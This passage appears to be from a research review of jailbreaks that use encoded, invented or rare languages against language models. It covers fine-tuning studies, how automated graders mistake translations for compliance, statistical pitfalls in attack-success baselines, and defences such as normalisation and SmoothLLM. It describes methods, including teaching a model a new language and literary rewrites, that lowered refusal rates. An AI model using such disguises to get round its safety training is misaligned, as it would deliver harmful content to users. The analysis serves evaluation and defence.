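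### Teaching a model a new language

Another approach is to teach the model the language first. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) taught a small Llama 3 model three languages it could not previously use: Newari, a natural language of Nepal; an altered form of Newari that no longer shared recognisable words with Hindi or Nepali; and a code that replaced English letters with symbols from another script. The last two are disguised versions of existing languages, so neither has the independently invented grammar of Tikauian or Klingon.

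They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on about 52,000 harmless instructions and answers in each language. For Newari and altered Newari, they also trained a second copy on data that included 10% translations to and from English. They then gave every copy 100 harmful requests, in English and in its new language. The researchers decoded the replies and translated them back into English, and GPT-4o graded them.

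| Language taught | Translations in training | Unsafe, English (%) | Unsafe, new language (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newari | No | 32 | 44 | +12 |
| Newari | Yes | 44 | 49 | +5 |
| Altered Newari | No | 28 | 65 | +37 |
| Altered Newari | Yes | 42 | 67 | +25 |
| Letter code | No | 32 | 59 | +27 |

Upadhayay and Behzadan summarise this as up to 67% unsafe replies in a new language, compared with at most 44% in English. These figures come from different copies of the model. The copy that reached 67% gave unsafe replies to 42% of the English requests, a difference of 25 percentage points. The largest difference within one copy was 37 points, and the smallest was 5, which could be due to chance.

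The differences suggest that the language of a request mattered once the model had learned that language. All five copies gave unsafe replies to at least 28% of the English requests, but the comparison does not include the original model, so it's unclear how much of that came from the fine-tuning. Upadhayay and Behzadan cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal even without a new language. A copy fine-tuned on the same instructions in English would have shown whether the new languages weakened refusal further.

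The translations in the training data raised unsafe replies by 12 and 14 points in English and by 5 and 2 points in the new languages. Linking a new language to English apparently weakened refusal in English and did not strengthen it in the new language.

A second experiment gives a clearer sign that the language itself matters. The researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 4,000 harmless examples that taught it to reply in a new language. It then gave unsafe replies to 7% of requests in English and 31% in the new language. Because the model still refused nearly all the English requests, a general loss of refusal cannot explain the 31%. The researchers call the model GPT-4o mini in the text but GPT-4o in the table, so it is unclear which one they tested.

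The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without fine-tuning, by teaching it a new language within the prompt. It gave unsafe replies to 57% of the requests in that language. The paper's text reports 0% unsafe replies in English, but its table lists all the English replies as unsafe, probably because two columns were swapped. If 0% is correct, this is the largest difference in the study, and fine-tuning cannot be the cause. However, the prompt also told Claude to reply only in the new language, and the researchers do not say whether the English requests included a similar instruction. Other models could not produce coherent replies this way.

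To explain the results, Upadhayay and Behzadan examined how strongly four of the Llama copies favoured English tokens at each layer while replying in Newari or altered Newari. From about layer 25 of 32, the preference for English was stronger in safe replies than in unsafe ones. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on English, and that a late switch to the new language lets a model avoid refusing.

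Their other results fit this explanation less well. The copies trained with translations favoured English more strongly than the others, but gave more unsafe replies. The order of the two kinds of Newari also reversed. The copies trained without translations gave unsafe replies to 71% of the 51 questions in this analysis in Newari and 27% in altered Newari, compared with 44% and 65% in the main test. This analysis used different questions and gave GPT-4o only the first 100 tokens of each reply, and the size of the reversal shows how much the rates depend on such choices.

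### Why broken-up English is only a partial guide

Broken-up English and invented words both give the model unfamiliar sequences of tokens, so experiments on the first might suggest what happens with the second. Marmonier and colleagues note that words in their encrypted languages tend to split into many tokens. *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025), which studies phonetic misspelling in mixed Hindi and English, attributes the loss of refusal to a similar change in tokens.

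The comparison fails when the model has to understand the word. A model can often reassemble "el eph ant" because "elephant" appeared many times in its pre-training data. "Tolwen" may split into just as many tokens, but there is no familiar word to recover. Li and colleagues' models often failed to identify familiar words that had been broken up, and a newly invented word would be almost impossible to identify without context.

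Fragmentation may also matter less for invented words than for English ones. Refusal training could not have linked "tolwen" to a harmful meaning even if the word were a single token. If a model refused less often in an invented language, token splitting would therefore not necessarily be the cause. Researchers could test this by teaching a model the same language in two spellings, one that the tokeniser splits into few tokens and one that it splits into many. None of the studies of invented languages made this comparison.

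A model also has to learn what an invented word means, and each way of teaching it changes something besides the tokens. A dictionary in the prompt puts the English word next to the invented one, so a harmful term would appear with its usual tokens and could trigger a refusal. Leaving difficult words in English, as in Tikauian, has the same problem. Fine-tuning keeps the English words out of the prompt, but fine-tuning alone can weaken refusal. The meaning of broken-up English comes from pre-training, so researchers can alter the text without changing the model or the rest of the prompt.

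Models already understand Esperanto, so using it avoids these complications. But they learned it from training text, so separating the effect of the tokens from that of the training data would be as hard in Esperanto as in a natural language.

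## How graders mistake translation for compliance

A model given a request in an unfamiliar language may translate or explain it without carrying it out. Some graders count such a reply as harmful compliance because it contains no refusal. In the Failure-First test of a generated language, one grading method gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% and another gave 52.5%.

### Four kinds of grader

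A keyword rule searches a reply for fixed features, often refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Failure-First's rule also treats step-by-step formatting as a sign of compliance. Failure-First's *Grader Comparison Report* gives the example of a refusal that continues with "Step 1: Understand the policy", which the rule counted as compliance. An English phrase list also misses refusals in other languages.

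A model grader reads the whole reply, but it may be unable to interpret the language and may have no suitable label for a translation. It can also refuse to grade, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model for most of its graders.

Rubrics such as StrongREJECT score both whether a model answers and how good the answer is. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the rubric, found that earlier automated graders greatly overstated jailbreak success, because the tricks that get past safety training also tend to make answers worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that for ciphers and rare languages, StrongREJECT scores were often much lower than the refusal rates would suggest. A low score on an encoded request can therefore mean either a refusal or a poor answer, and a separate refusal rate is needed to tell them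 apart.

Human annotators can easily recognise a translation if they read the language, but many studies cannot find annotators who do. Marx and Dunaiski relied on translations of the replies back into English, and warn that this may have distorted the meaning. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that annotators were also inconsistent, sometimes changing their minds when they reviewed the same prompt again.

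### From 92.7% to 52.5%

Failure-First's keyword rule counted 76 of 82 replies from Llama 3.3 70B as successes. When the researchers read the replies, they found that Llama had often treated the text as a language puzzle. Those replies contained comments on the unusual format, attempts to decipher the words and explanations of what the request seemed to mean. They were long, detailed and helpful in tone, which was enough for the rule to count them as successes.

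The model grader that produced the lower figure had no label for translations. It classed 79 of 80 replies as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal, so nearly all the translations must be in those three groups. Failure-First does not report how many are in each, and some may still be counted in the 52.5%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a count of translations from a test of rare natural languages. The test used 50 harmful requests on each of three models and compared three graders. The attack success rate was 96.0% under a keyword rule, 62.7% under a scorer trained for the task, and 2.7% under a third grader, SR-Q. Translation was the most successful of eight attacks according to the first two graders and the least successful according to SR-Q.

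The researchers then read 50 replies that the trained scorer had selected from one of the models, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. SR-Q may be too strict, but at least for Vicuna, most of the replies that were not refusals still did not answer the request.

### Regrading the rest of the project

Failure-First also compared its keyword rule with a model grader across its other experiments. The model grader confirmed 95% of the rule's refusals but only 12% of its successes. After the project regraded 922 of those successes, its overall ASR fell from 36.2% to 15.9%.

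These figures do not fit together well. If only 12% of the successes were real, the ASR should have fallen to about 4%. The 12% and the 15.9% may come from different sets of replies, but Failure-First does not explain the difference. Failure-First's *We Were Wrong* later compared 4,875 replies and confirmed 33% of the rule's successes.

The rule can also make the ASR too low. Failure-First's *When Your Safety Evaluator Is Wrong* reports that the rule gave GPT-5.2 an ASR of 84%, compared with 42.1% from a model grader. For Claude, the rule gave 4% and the model grader gave 30.4%. Each of the model grader's figures comes from only about 20 replies, but the errors still vary too much for a single correction factor to correct old results.

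Grading errors can also distort comparisons between two conditions, because changing the prompt can change the style of the replies. In one Failure-First experiment, a one-line safety instruction seemed to lower the ASR only from 50% to 40%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded the same replies, the ASR fell from 33.3% to 6.7%. The instruction had led models to discuss the danger at length before refusing, and the rule counted that discussion as compliance. Each condition had 30 replies, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the same error could distort a comparison between encoded and plain requests.

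### The replacement grader

The 52.5% figure may also be unreliable. The grader was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model whose replies it labelled. Failure-First estimates the grader's error rate on long replies at 10 to 20%, and has not compared its labels for the translation behaviour with human labels.

If 20% of the 80 labels were wrong, and all in the same direction, the true ASR could be as low as 32.5% or as high as 72.5%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out. But if the grader tended to mistake translations for compliance, those errors would all raise the measured ASR.

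It is unclear what the error rate measures. Failure-First's *The Evaluation Paradox* reports that the grader is about 80 to 85% accurate on short replies, but it lists the 10 to 20% figure for long replies under "ERROR". Elsewhere the project uses that word for replies that received no usable label. If it means the same here, the grader's accuracy on long replies is unknown.

Another small grader did much worse. Failure-First's *When Your Safety Grader Is Wrong* describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that labelled only 3 of 20 test replies correctly. More than half of its verdicts were "partial compliance". Regrading one experiment it had scored raised the rate of full compliance from 30% to 65%, but lowered the combined rate of full and partial compliance from 100% to 85%.

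Larger models do better on easy cases. In Failure-First's *The Benchmark You Cited Might Be Wrong*, six of seven graders with 4 to 30 billion parameters correctly labelled all 20 obvious refusals and obviously harmful answers. The seventh, the largest, got four wrong. On ambiguous replies, agreement between graders fell to a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A translation that also hints at an answer is likely to be ambiguous.

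Failure-First now uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as its main grader, but its later audit found only 76 replies with human labels. Those labels only classify replies as safe or as successful attacks, so they cannot be used to check whether a grader correctly separates partial from full compliance.

### Five outcomes instead of two

Much of the confusion comes from sorting different kinds of reply into only two categories. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about baking, and a researcher asks it for 100 bread recipes, first in plain English and then in an encoded form. The table gives invented results.

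| Outcome | Example reply | Plain English | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with baking." | 85 | 20 |
| Failure to understand | "I don't recognise this language." | 0 | 25 |
| Translation or explanation | "This seems to ask how to bake rye bread." | 0 | 30 |
| Partial help | "You will need flour, water, salt and yeast." | 5 | 15 |
| Usable help | A full recipe with amounts and baking times | 10 | 10 |

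If every reply except a refusal counts as a success, encoding raises the ASR by 65 percentage points, from 15% to 80%. If only partial and usable help count, encoding raises it by 10 points, from 15% to 25%. If only usable help counts, encoding has no effect.

Merging categories in the other direction can hide a real change. If the researcher counts failures to understand and translations as refusals, the refusal rate falls only from 85% to 75%. But the model openly refused 85 of the plain requests and only 20 of the encoded ones. It no longer refused most requests, but poor understanding kept it from producing the recipes.

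Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, found a real gap of this kind in models that read images. They note that many studies calculate

ASR = 1 − refusal rate

One study sorted each response into one of three categories: refusal, failure to follow the instruction, or successful attack. In a test that presented harmful requests as pictures of text, Llama 3.2 Vision refused 12% of the requests, failed to follow 84% and complied with 4%. The usual formula, which counts every response other than a refusal as a successful attack, would have given an attack success rate (ASR) of 88%.

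Marx and Dunaiski found that language changed the mix of replies to single requests but did not significantly change the rate of harmful ones. The choice of categories also explains this difference, because they merged harmless replies with irrelevant ones when they tested the rate of harmful replies.

### How much model graders disagree

Li and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the grader by having three commercial models label the same 200 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. There were 50 replies each from the original model, two retrained versions, and a version with a separate safety filter. The table shows the share of replies that each grader, and the majority of graders, labelled as partly or fully harmful.

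| Version of Llama | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 48 | 36 | 32 |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse replies | 24 | 42 | 32 | 36 |
| With a safety filter | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Trained on examples of refusals | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The graders differed by up to 18 percentage points on the same replies. Pairs of graders agreed on the label for 78.7% of replies on average, and all three agreed on 70.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that differences of less than 10 points between versions are too small to interpret.

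Under every grader, the last two versions had much lower rates than the first two, but the order within each pair varied. Claude reversed the order of the last two versions, and the majority verdict reversed the first two, though each reversal amounts to only two or three replies. The paper's claim that the ranking was the same under every grader therefore holds only for the large differences. No human labels were available to show which grader was most accurate.

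Changing the grader can reverse how two models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a keyword-style rule, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet under a ChatGPT grader.

Comparing a grader's decisions with human labels can show what kind of mistakes it makes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four graders on 596 replies that people had already labelled. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models were about as accurate in what they flagged, at 81 to 94%, but found only 6 to 65% of the harmful replies. For every 100 harmful replies in the set, the classifier would flag about 117 replies, including some harmless ones, and the weakest chat model would flag six or seven.

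### Grading in other languages

In a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies, Vij and colleagues compared a model grader with human annotators in ten languages. The grader's labels differed from the annotators' for 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but for 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. Scarce training data cannot be the main reason, because Japanese and Mandarin have far more text online than Swahili. The tests did not use exactly the same requests in every language, which may explain some of the variation.

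Disagreements arose most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader often accepted these replies as safe, which would make the ASR too low. Some replies were too garbled to judge, so the annotators introduced a "not applicable" label. One answer in Telugu to a question about someone's parents switched between languages and began discussing a film star's career.

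A grader can also change its verdict when only the language changes. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated 56 English requests about violence, crime and similar topics, along with the replies, into five languages. Six model graders then judged every version. Each grader was more consistent across languages about whether a reply was a refusal (agreement of 0.86 to 0.99 on a scale similar to kappa) than about whether it was safe (0.37 to 0.80). Refusal is evidently easier to judge, although errors in the machine translations may have caused some of the inconsistency.

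The problem also appears outside safety. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five kinds of task in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3 for agreement across languages.

Other studies found much better agreement between model graders and people. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappa values of 0.81 to 0.84 between a model grader and native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Marathi on whether replies were safe. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports over 92% agreement across ten languages, based on 1,280 replies. Model graders can therefore work well outside English, but a grader that is accurate in one language may not be accurate in another. The TukaBench grader, for example, agreed with native speakers far more often in Swahili than in Amharic.

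Researchers often skip this check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned model graders, of which only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of those 33 relied on a single grader, and the survey found that researchers tended to trust its verdicts too much.

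## Why a plain-English baseline on a permissive model can hide an effect

A comparison with plain English can hide an encoding's effect even if every answer is graded correctly. Suppose a model answers 53% of a set of harmful requests both in plain English and in an encoded form. The encoding may have done nothing, or it may have removed many refusals while making other requests unreadable, so that the gains and losses cancelled out. This can happen only on a permissive model, because a model that answers almost no harmful requests in plain English has almost no answers to lose.

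### How gains and losses cancel out

Let b be the plain-English attack success rate (ASR), u the chance that the model understands an encoded request, and r the share of refusals that the encoding removes when the model understands the request.

A model that doesn't understand a request gives no harmful answer. If it does understand, it can reach a harmful answer in two ways. With probability b, the request is one that it would have answered in plain English anyway. With probability 1 − b, the request is one that it would have refused, and the encoding removes a share r of those refusals. This gives

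ASR = u × [b + (1 − b)r]

With u = 0.75, b = 0.53 and r = 0.38, the result is 0.75 × [0.53 + 0.47 × 0.38] = 0.53, the same as the baseline. Out of 100 requests, the model would have answered 53 in plain English, but it now fails to understand about 13 of these. It would have refused the other 47, but it now answers about 13. The total stays at 53, although the outcome has changed for about 26 requests.

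On a strict model with b = 0.01, the same u and r give 0.75 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.38] = 0.29, so the ASR rises from 1% to 29%.

Subtracting b from the formula gives the encoding effect:

effect = ur(1 − b) − b(1 − u)

The first term is the gain from lost refusals, and the second is the loss from misunderstanding. With these values of u and r, the two are equal at a baseline of 53%. At a baseline of 80%, the ASR would fall to 66%, even though the encoding removed 38% of the refusals of requests the model understood.

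*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* may show a fall of this kind in its test of translated requests. The grader SR-Q counted 12 of 50 plain requests to the permissive model Vicuna as successes but only 3 of 50 translated ones, even though each translated request had four tries and each plain one had one. The other two graders recorded rises, but when the researchers read replies to translated requests, they found that most had only translated the request. Misunderstanding may also explain why translation lowered success in Marx and Dunaiski's scripted conversations, which already succeeded 73% of the time in English.

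The formula simplifies by assuming that the model understands the requests it would refuse and those it would answer equally well, and that the encoding never causes new refusals. A model that refuses any strange-looking text would violate the second assumption.

The share r can also differ between models, even strict ones. Akinode and colleagues' results for African languages give a rough estimate of r if we assume the models understood every prompt they did not deflect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each gave harmful answers to 2% of the English versions of the translated prompts, but r is about 37% for Haiku and 3% for Opus. The 29% in the example therefore shows what a permissive baseline could hide, but does not predict what a strict model would do.

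### The Failure-First comparison

In its test of a generated language, Failure-First counted 42 of 80 encoded replies as full compliance (52.5%) and 8 of 15 plain ones (53.3%), a difference of −0.8 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference is

−0.008 ± 1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 / 80 + 0.533 × 0.467 / 15) = −0.008 ± 0.275

or −28 to +27 points. The encoding could have lowered the ASR by a quarter or raised it by a quarter, and the result would not look unusual in either case. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 15 plain requests. With an unlimited number of encoded replies, the margin would still be about 25 points either way.

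Reusing source prompts makes the result even less certain. If the outcomes for the five variants of each of the 17 prompts were correlated at 0.5, the 80 replies would provide about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly −32 to +30 points.

Collecting more replies would not be enough to fix the comparison, because the same two percentages fit very different explanations. Llama may have understood nearly every encoded request and kept all its refusals (r = 0), or understood only 52.5% of the requests and refused none of those (r = 1). Values of r in between also fit, given a suitable u, so we cannot tell from the totals which explanation is right.

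The plain requests came from old jailbreak prompts, some of which told the model to play a character without rules. Failure-First warned before running the English comparison that such prompts might work equally well in plain English. The 53.3% therefore partly reflects the jailbreaks, and the comparison tests whether encoding adds anything to prompts that already worked about half the time.

The comparison doesn't show whether there is an effect. Failure-First interprets it similarly, attributing the result to Llama's permissiveness, and recommends testing a model whose plain-English attack success rate is near zero.

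### How many requests a test needs

A strict model also makes an effect cheaper to detect, because outcomes vary most when success is about as likely as failure. The usual approximation for two separate groups of n requests is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the plain and encoded success rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level.

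| Plain ASR (%) | Encoded ASR (%) | Rise (points) | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | about 100 |
| 53 | 62 | 9 | about 470 |
| 53 | 57.3 | 4.3 | about 2,100 |

The first two rows compare rises of the same size. The last row is the fairer comparison with the first because it shows the same encoding on a permissive model. If the model always understands an encoding, and the encoding removes 9% of its refusals, a baseline of 1% rises to 10%, but a baseline of 53% rises only to 57.3%. Detecting the smaller rise takes about 20 times as many requests.

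Sending each request in both forms reduces the number of requests needed, because each request serves as its own control. Suppose the encoding turns 19% of all requests from refused to answered and 10% from answered to refused or misunderstood. Detecting the net rise of 9 points would take about 280 pairs, compared with two groups of 470 separate requests.

Repeating the same few requests many times is a poor substitute for testing more requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether a model is more likely to grant a small request after refusing a larger one. The main experiment used 60 requests, with ten replies to each in every condition. Most of the variation in the effect came from real differences between requests, so adding requests would have improved precision more than adding replies. Jordan calculated confidence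 intervals by resampling whole requests, which avoids treating ten replies to one request as ten independent results. The same method would suit Failure-First's 17 prompts.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. In their example, a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another cannot show which treatment is better, however many patients it enrols. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

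To meet the first condition, researchers must define what counts as success, which wider set of harmful requests their sample represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries each request gets. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a published comparison failed this condition because it gave two attack methods different numbers of tries. It reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B for varying the settings that control randomness, and 31% for searching for text to add to the prompt. The first method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply.

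They then varied the settings on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for single replies stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with randomness. More randomness gave many requests a small chance of success that they had not had before, and that chance became large over 49 tries.

Plain requests benefit from extra tries in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and none succeeded with one reply each. When the model gave 100 replies to each request at the software's default level of randomness, half the requests succeeded at least once according to SR-Q. The researchers, reading the replies informally, put the figure at about 42%. They recommend reporting two plain baselines, one with a single try and one with as many tries as the attack. An experiment that picks the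 best of several encodings needs the second baseline.

The second condition can fail even when both sides use the same grader. If the true ASR is a, and the grader catches a share h of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then on average

measured ASR = h × a + f × (1 − a)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the grader grades 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the measured ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if h and f are 76% and 16% for the first system but 90% and 30% for the second. h and f can also differ between encoded and plain requests to a single model, for instance if the grader mistakes translations for answers.

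### Requests kept because the model refused them

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model would refuse the same request again, so keeping only the requests that a permissive model refused once may not give a strict baseline.

Suppose a model always answers 40 of 100 requests, always refuses another 40, and answers the remaining 20 half the time. If a researcher sends each request once in plain English, the model refuses about 50, including 10 from the borderline group. If the researcher sends those 50 again in plain English, the model answers about 5. An encoding with no effect would also produce about 5 answers, but a researcher who assumed a baseline of zero would report a rise of 10 percentage points. If the model answered all 100 requests half the time, the false rise would be 50 points. The error is small on strict models because they have few borderline requests.

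Sampling more replies before choosing the requests reduces the problem. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled 25 outputs per prompt and counted a prompt as consistently refused only if at least 80% of the outputs scored below 0.2 on StrongREJECT. Some prompts that met this threshold could still produce an occasional answer.

Measuring the baseline again after choosing the questions removes the bias introduced by that choice. Jordan kept questions that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, then asked them again in the main experiment, where Opus answered 29.3% of the time. Using the earlier refusals as the baseline would have made almost any later change to the prompt look effective.

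### Seven models with direct and disguised requests

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested one permissive model and six strict ones. They sent each model 50 direct harmful requests and 50 disguised with ciphers, altered spelling, separated letters or other languages. The table shows how many replies a model grader rated partly or fully harmful.

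| Model | Direct (%) | Disguised (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 72 | +26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 60 | +56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 62 | +58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 56 | +56 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0 | 62 | +62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 64 | +64 |

Mistral had the smallest rise but the highest final rate, as the formula predicts. With u = 0.86 and r = 0.70 for every model, the formula gives 72% for Mistral and 60% for a model with a baseline of zero. The disguises could therefore have removed the same share of refusals on Mistral as on the strict models, even though Mistral's rise was less than half as large. These values are only fitted to the totals, and others would also fit if u and r varied between models.

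The design limits what these rises prove. Niloy and Rahaman do not say whether the 50 disguised requests were the 50 direct ones with only the form changed. If the disguised set asked for milder things, some of the rise came from the content. Each request also got only one reply, at a random setting. Treating the two sets as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 7 to 45 points for Mistral's rise.

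The grader is a larger concern. It rated only 7.1% of the disguised replies as fully harmful, or about 25 of 350, so most of the 62.3% average consists of partial answers. The grader was Phi-4, which was also one of the seven models under test, and it was given only the first 500 characters of each reply. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Niloy and Rahaman also decided to count partial answers after seeing the grader's results.

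Even Mistral's baseline depends on the grader. Grading by matching refusal phrases put it at 16% instead of 46%, which would make Mistral look much stricter. The results are good evidence that a small rise on a permissive model can accompany large rises on strict ones, but the sizes of the rises are provisional.

### Harmful requests rewritten in literary styles

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) had a much lower baseline. A model rewrote harmful requests from a public safety test in five styles, including a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the ASR was 3.84% for the original requests and between 36.8% and 64.7% for the rewritten ones, depending on the style.

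With a baseline this low, misunderstanding could have offset at most 3.84 points of any gain. The benchmark therefore avoids the problem that affects the Failure-First comparison, and the rise of about 50 points is far too large to be sampling error.

But it does not measure an encoding effect, because the rewritten prompts changed the task as well as the style. Each one asked the model to interpret or analyse the text in a way that would lead it to produce the harmful content. Galisai and colleagues intended this to create a conflict between completing the task and the model's training to refuse. A researcher could separate the two causes by adding the same analytical task to the original requests without changing their style.

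The grading may also have widened the gap. Three models judged each reply without seeing the request, under instructions to mark uncertain cases as unsafe. A literary analysis that touches on a crime is more likely to leave a judge uncertain than a plain refusal is, so this rule probably raised the unsafe rate more for the rewritten requests. All three judges were among the 31 models under test.

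Strict models can differ greatly in how many refusals they lose. Anthropic's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 both started with rates of about 2 or 3%. The rate rose by 14 points to 16.7% for Anthropic's models and by 72.5 points to 74.1% for Kimi K2.5.

### A paired benchmark with a falling category

The baseline can vary between kinds of request as well as between models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, both in plain form and under 11 types of jailbreak. They had screened the requests on 12 models, keeping those that at least two models answered unsafely and most of the rest answered safely. They then measured a new baseline for the comparison instead of reusing the screening results.

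Unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7% overall. The rate rose most for violent crimes, which had the lowest baseline, going from 1.6% to 16.7%. It fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content, which had the highest baseline. The formula predicts this pattern if the jailbreaks made some requests harder to understand. But refusals may be harder to remove in some categories than others, and many of the jailbreaks used role-play or templates rather than encoding the request.

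Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the attack prompts than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have been robust, failed to interpret the altered prompts, or recognised and refused the jailbreak itself. They also mention grading errors and sampling settings as possible causes. The paired percentages don't show which of these explanations apply, so a fair baseline needs further checks alongside it.

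### A better test

A better test would send the same requests, in plain and encoded form, to both strict and permissive models. On a strict model, b is close to zero, so the formula reduces to ASR = u × r. If researchers have measured understanding (u) separately, they can divide the ASR by u to find r, the share of refusals that the encoding removed.

A permissive model provides an independent estimate of u, because it answers many requests in plain English and the researcher can count how many of those it still answers when they are encoded. In the example with 53 answers and 47 refusals, about 40 of the 53 answers remain, so u is about 0.75. About 13 of the 47 refusals, or 28%, become answers. Dividing 0.28 by 0.75 gives an r of about 0.37, close to the 0.38 used to construct the example. The researcher can make this estimate only by pairing each encoded request with its plain version,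 because the totals are the same with and without the encoding.

The pairing works only if the researcher knows which requests the model reliably answers or refuses, and one plain-English reply to each is not enough to tell. Collecting several replies to each plain request would show which requests are borderline. Comparing two batches of these replies would also show how many outcomes change by chance, without any encoding. The encoded requests should get the same number of tries.

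The researcher should test understanding in a separate conversation, for example by asking the model questions about harmless encoded texts. Harmful texts would be less reliable because the model might refuse to discuss a text it understood. The harmless texts should match the harmful requests in length, vocabulary and grammar. If they are easier to read, the estimate of u will be too high and the estimate of r too low.

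Harmless encoded requests can also serve as controls for refusal. Suppose a model answers every harmless request in plain English but refuses 30% of them when they are encoded, even though it can explain what they mean. It is reacting to the unusual form, so a low ASR for encoded harmful requests would not show that it had recognised the harm. If the model instead tried the harmless tasks and failed, that would suggest it could not follow encoded requests, as when Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a harmless request in Base64.

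For a strict model, about 100 different source requests would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 10%. The analysis should treat several encodings of the same request as one source. The researcher should define success before reading the replies, because counting or excluding partial answers can change the result more than the encoding does.

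## Defences and what they cost

Once a fair comparison shows that an encoding weakens refusal, a developer can clean up the text before the model reads it, block the request with a separate classifier, train the model to refuse more kinds of text, or have it reason before it answers. Any of these defences can make the service worse for people with harmless requests. Li and colleagues tried all of them on small open models, so their study gives the most direct comparison of these drawbacks, though it covers only altered English.

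### Cleaning up the text

The least demanding defence is to split the text into tokens again. This removes non-canonical tokenisations but leaves added spaces and misspellings in place. A service can deal with those by normalising the spelling, for example by changing "pengu1n" or "pEnGuIn" back to "penguin". The table shows how often normalising made a model refuse again after an alteration had stopped it from refusing.

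| Model | Numbers for letters (%) | Odd capitals (%) | Spaces inside words (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 80 | 33 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77 | 75 | 0 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 | 80 | 0 | 44 |

Normalising worked well for capitals and numbers but almost never worked for spaces. Llama's figure for numbers and Llama's and Gemma's figures for spaces are each based on three requests or fewer.

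Spaces are harder to repair because a program has to decide which ones are wrong. "Now here" could be a broken "nowhere" or what the writer meant. Normalising capitalisation can also damage harmless text, since "CO" is carbon monoxide and "Co" is cobalt. The restoration rates don't include this damage.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, instead alters the request further. It makes several randomly changed copies, gets a reply to each, and follows the majority. Li and colleagues used ten copies with 10% of the characters changed. Among requests that the models refused in plain English, the attack success rate (ASR) with this defence was between 4.5% (Qwen 3) and 20.2% (Mistral). Over-refusal fell by 1 to 4 percentage points on four models and rose by 2.4 points on Llama. The falls happened because a mistaken refusal is discarded when most of the copies get an answer. The main drawback is the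 extra computation, since the model has to process every copy.

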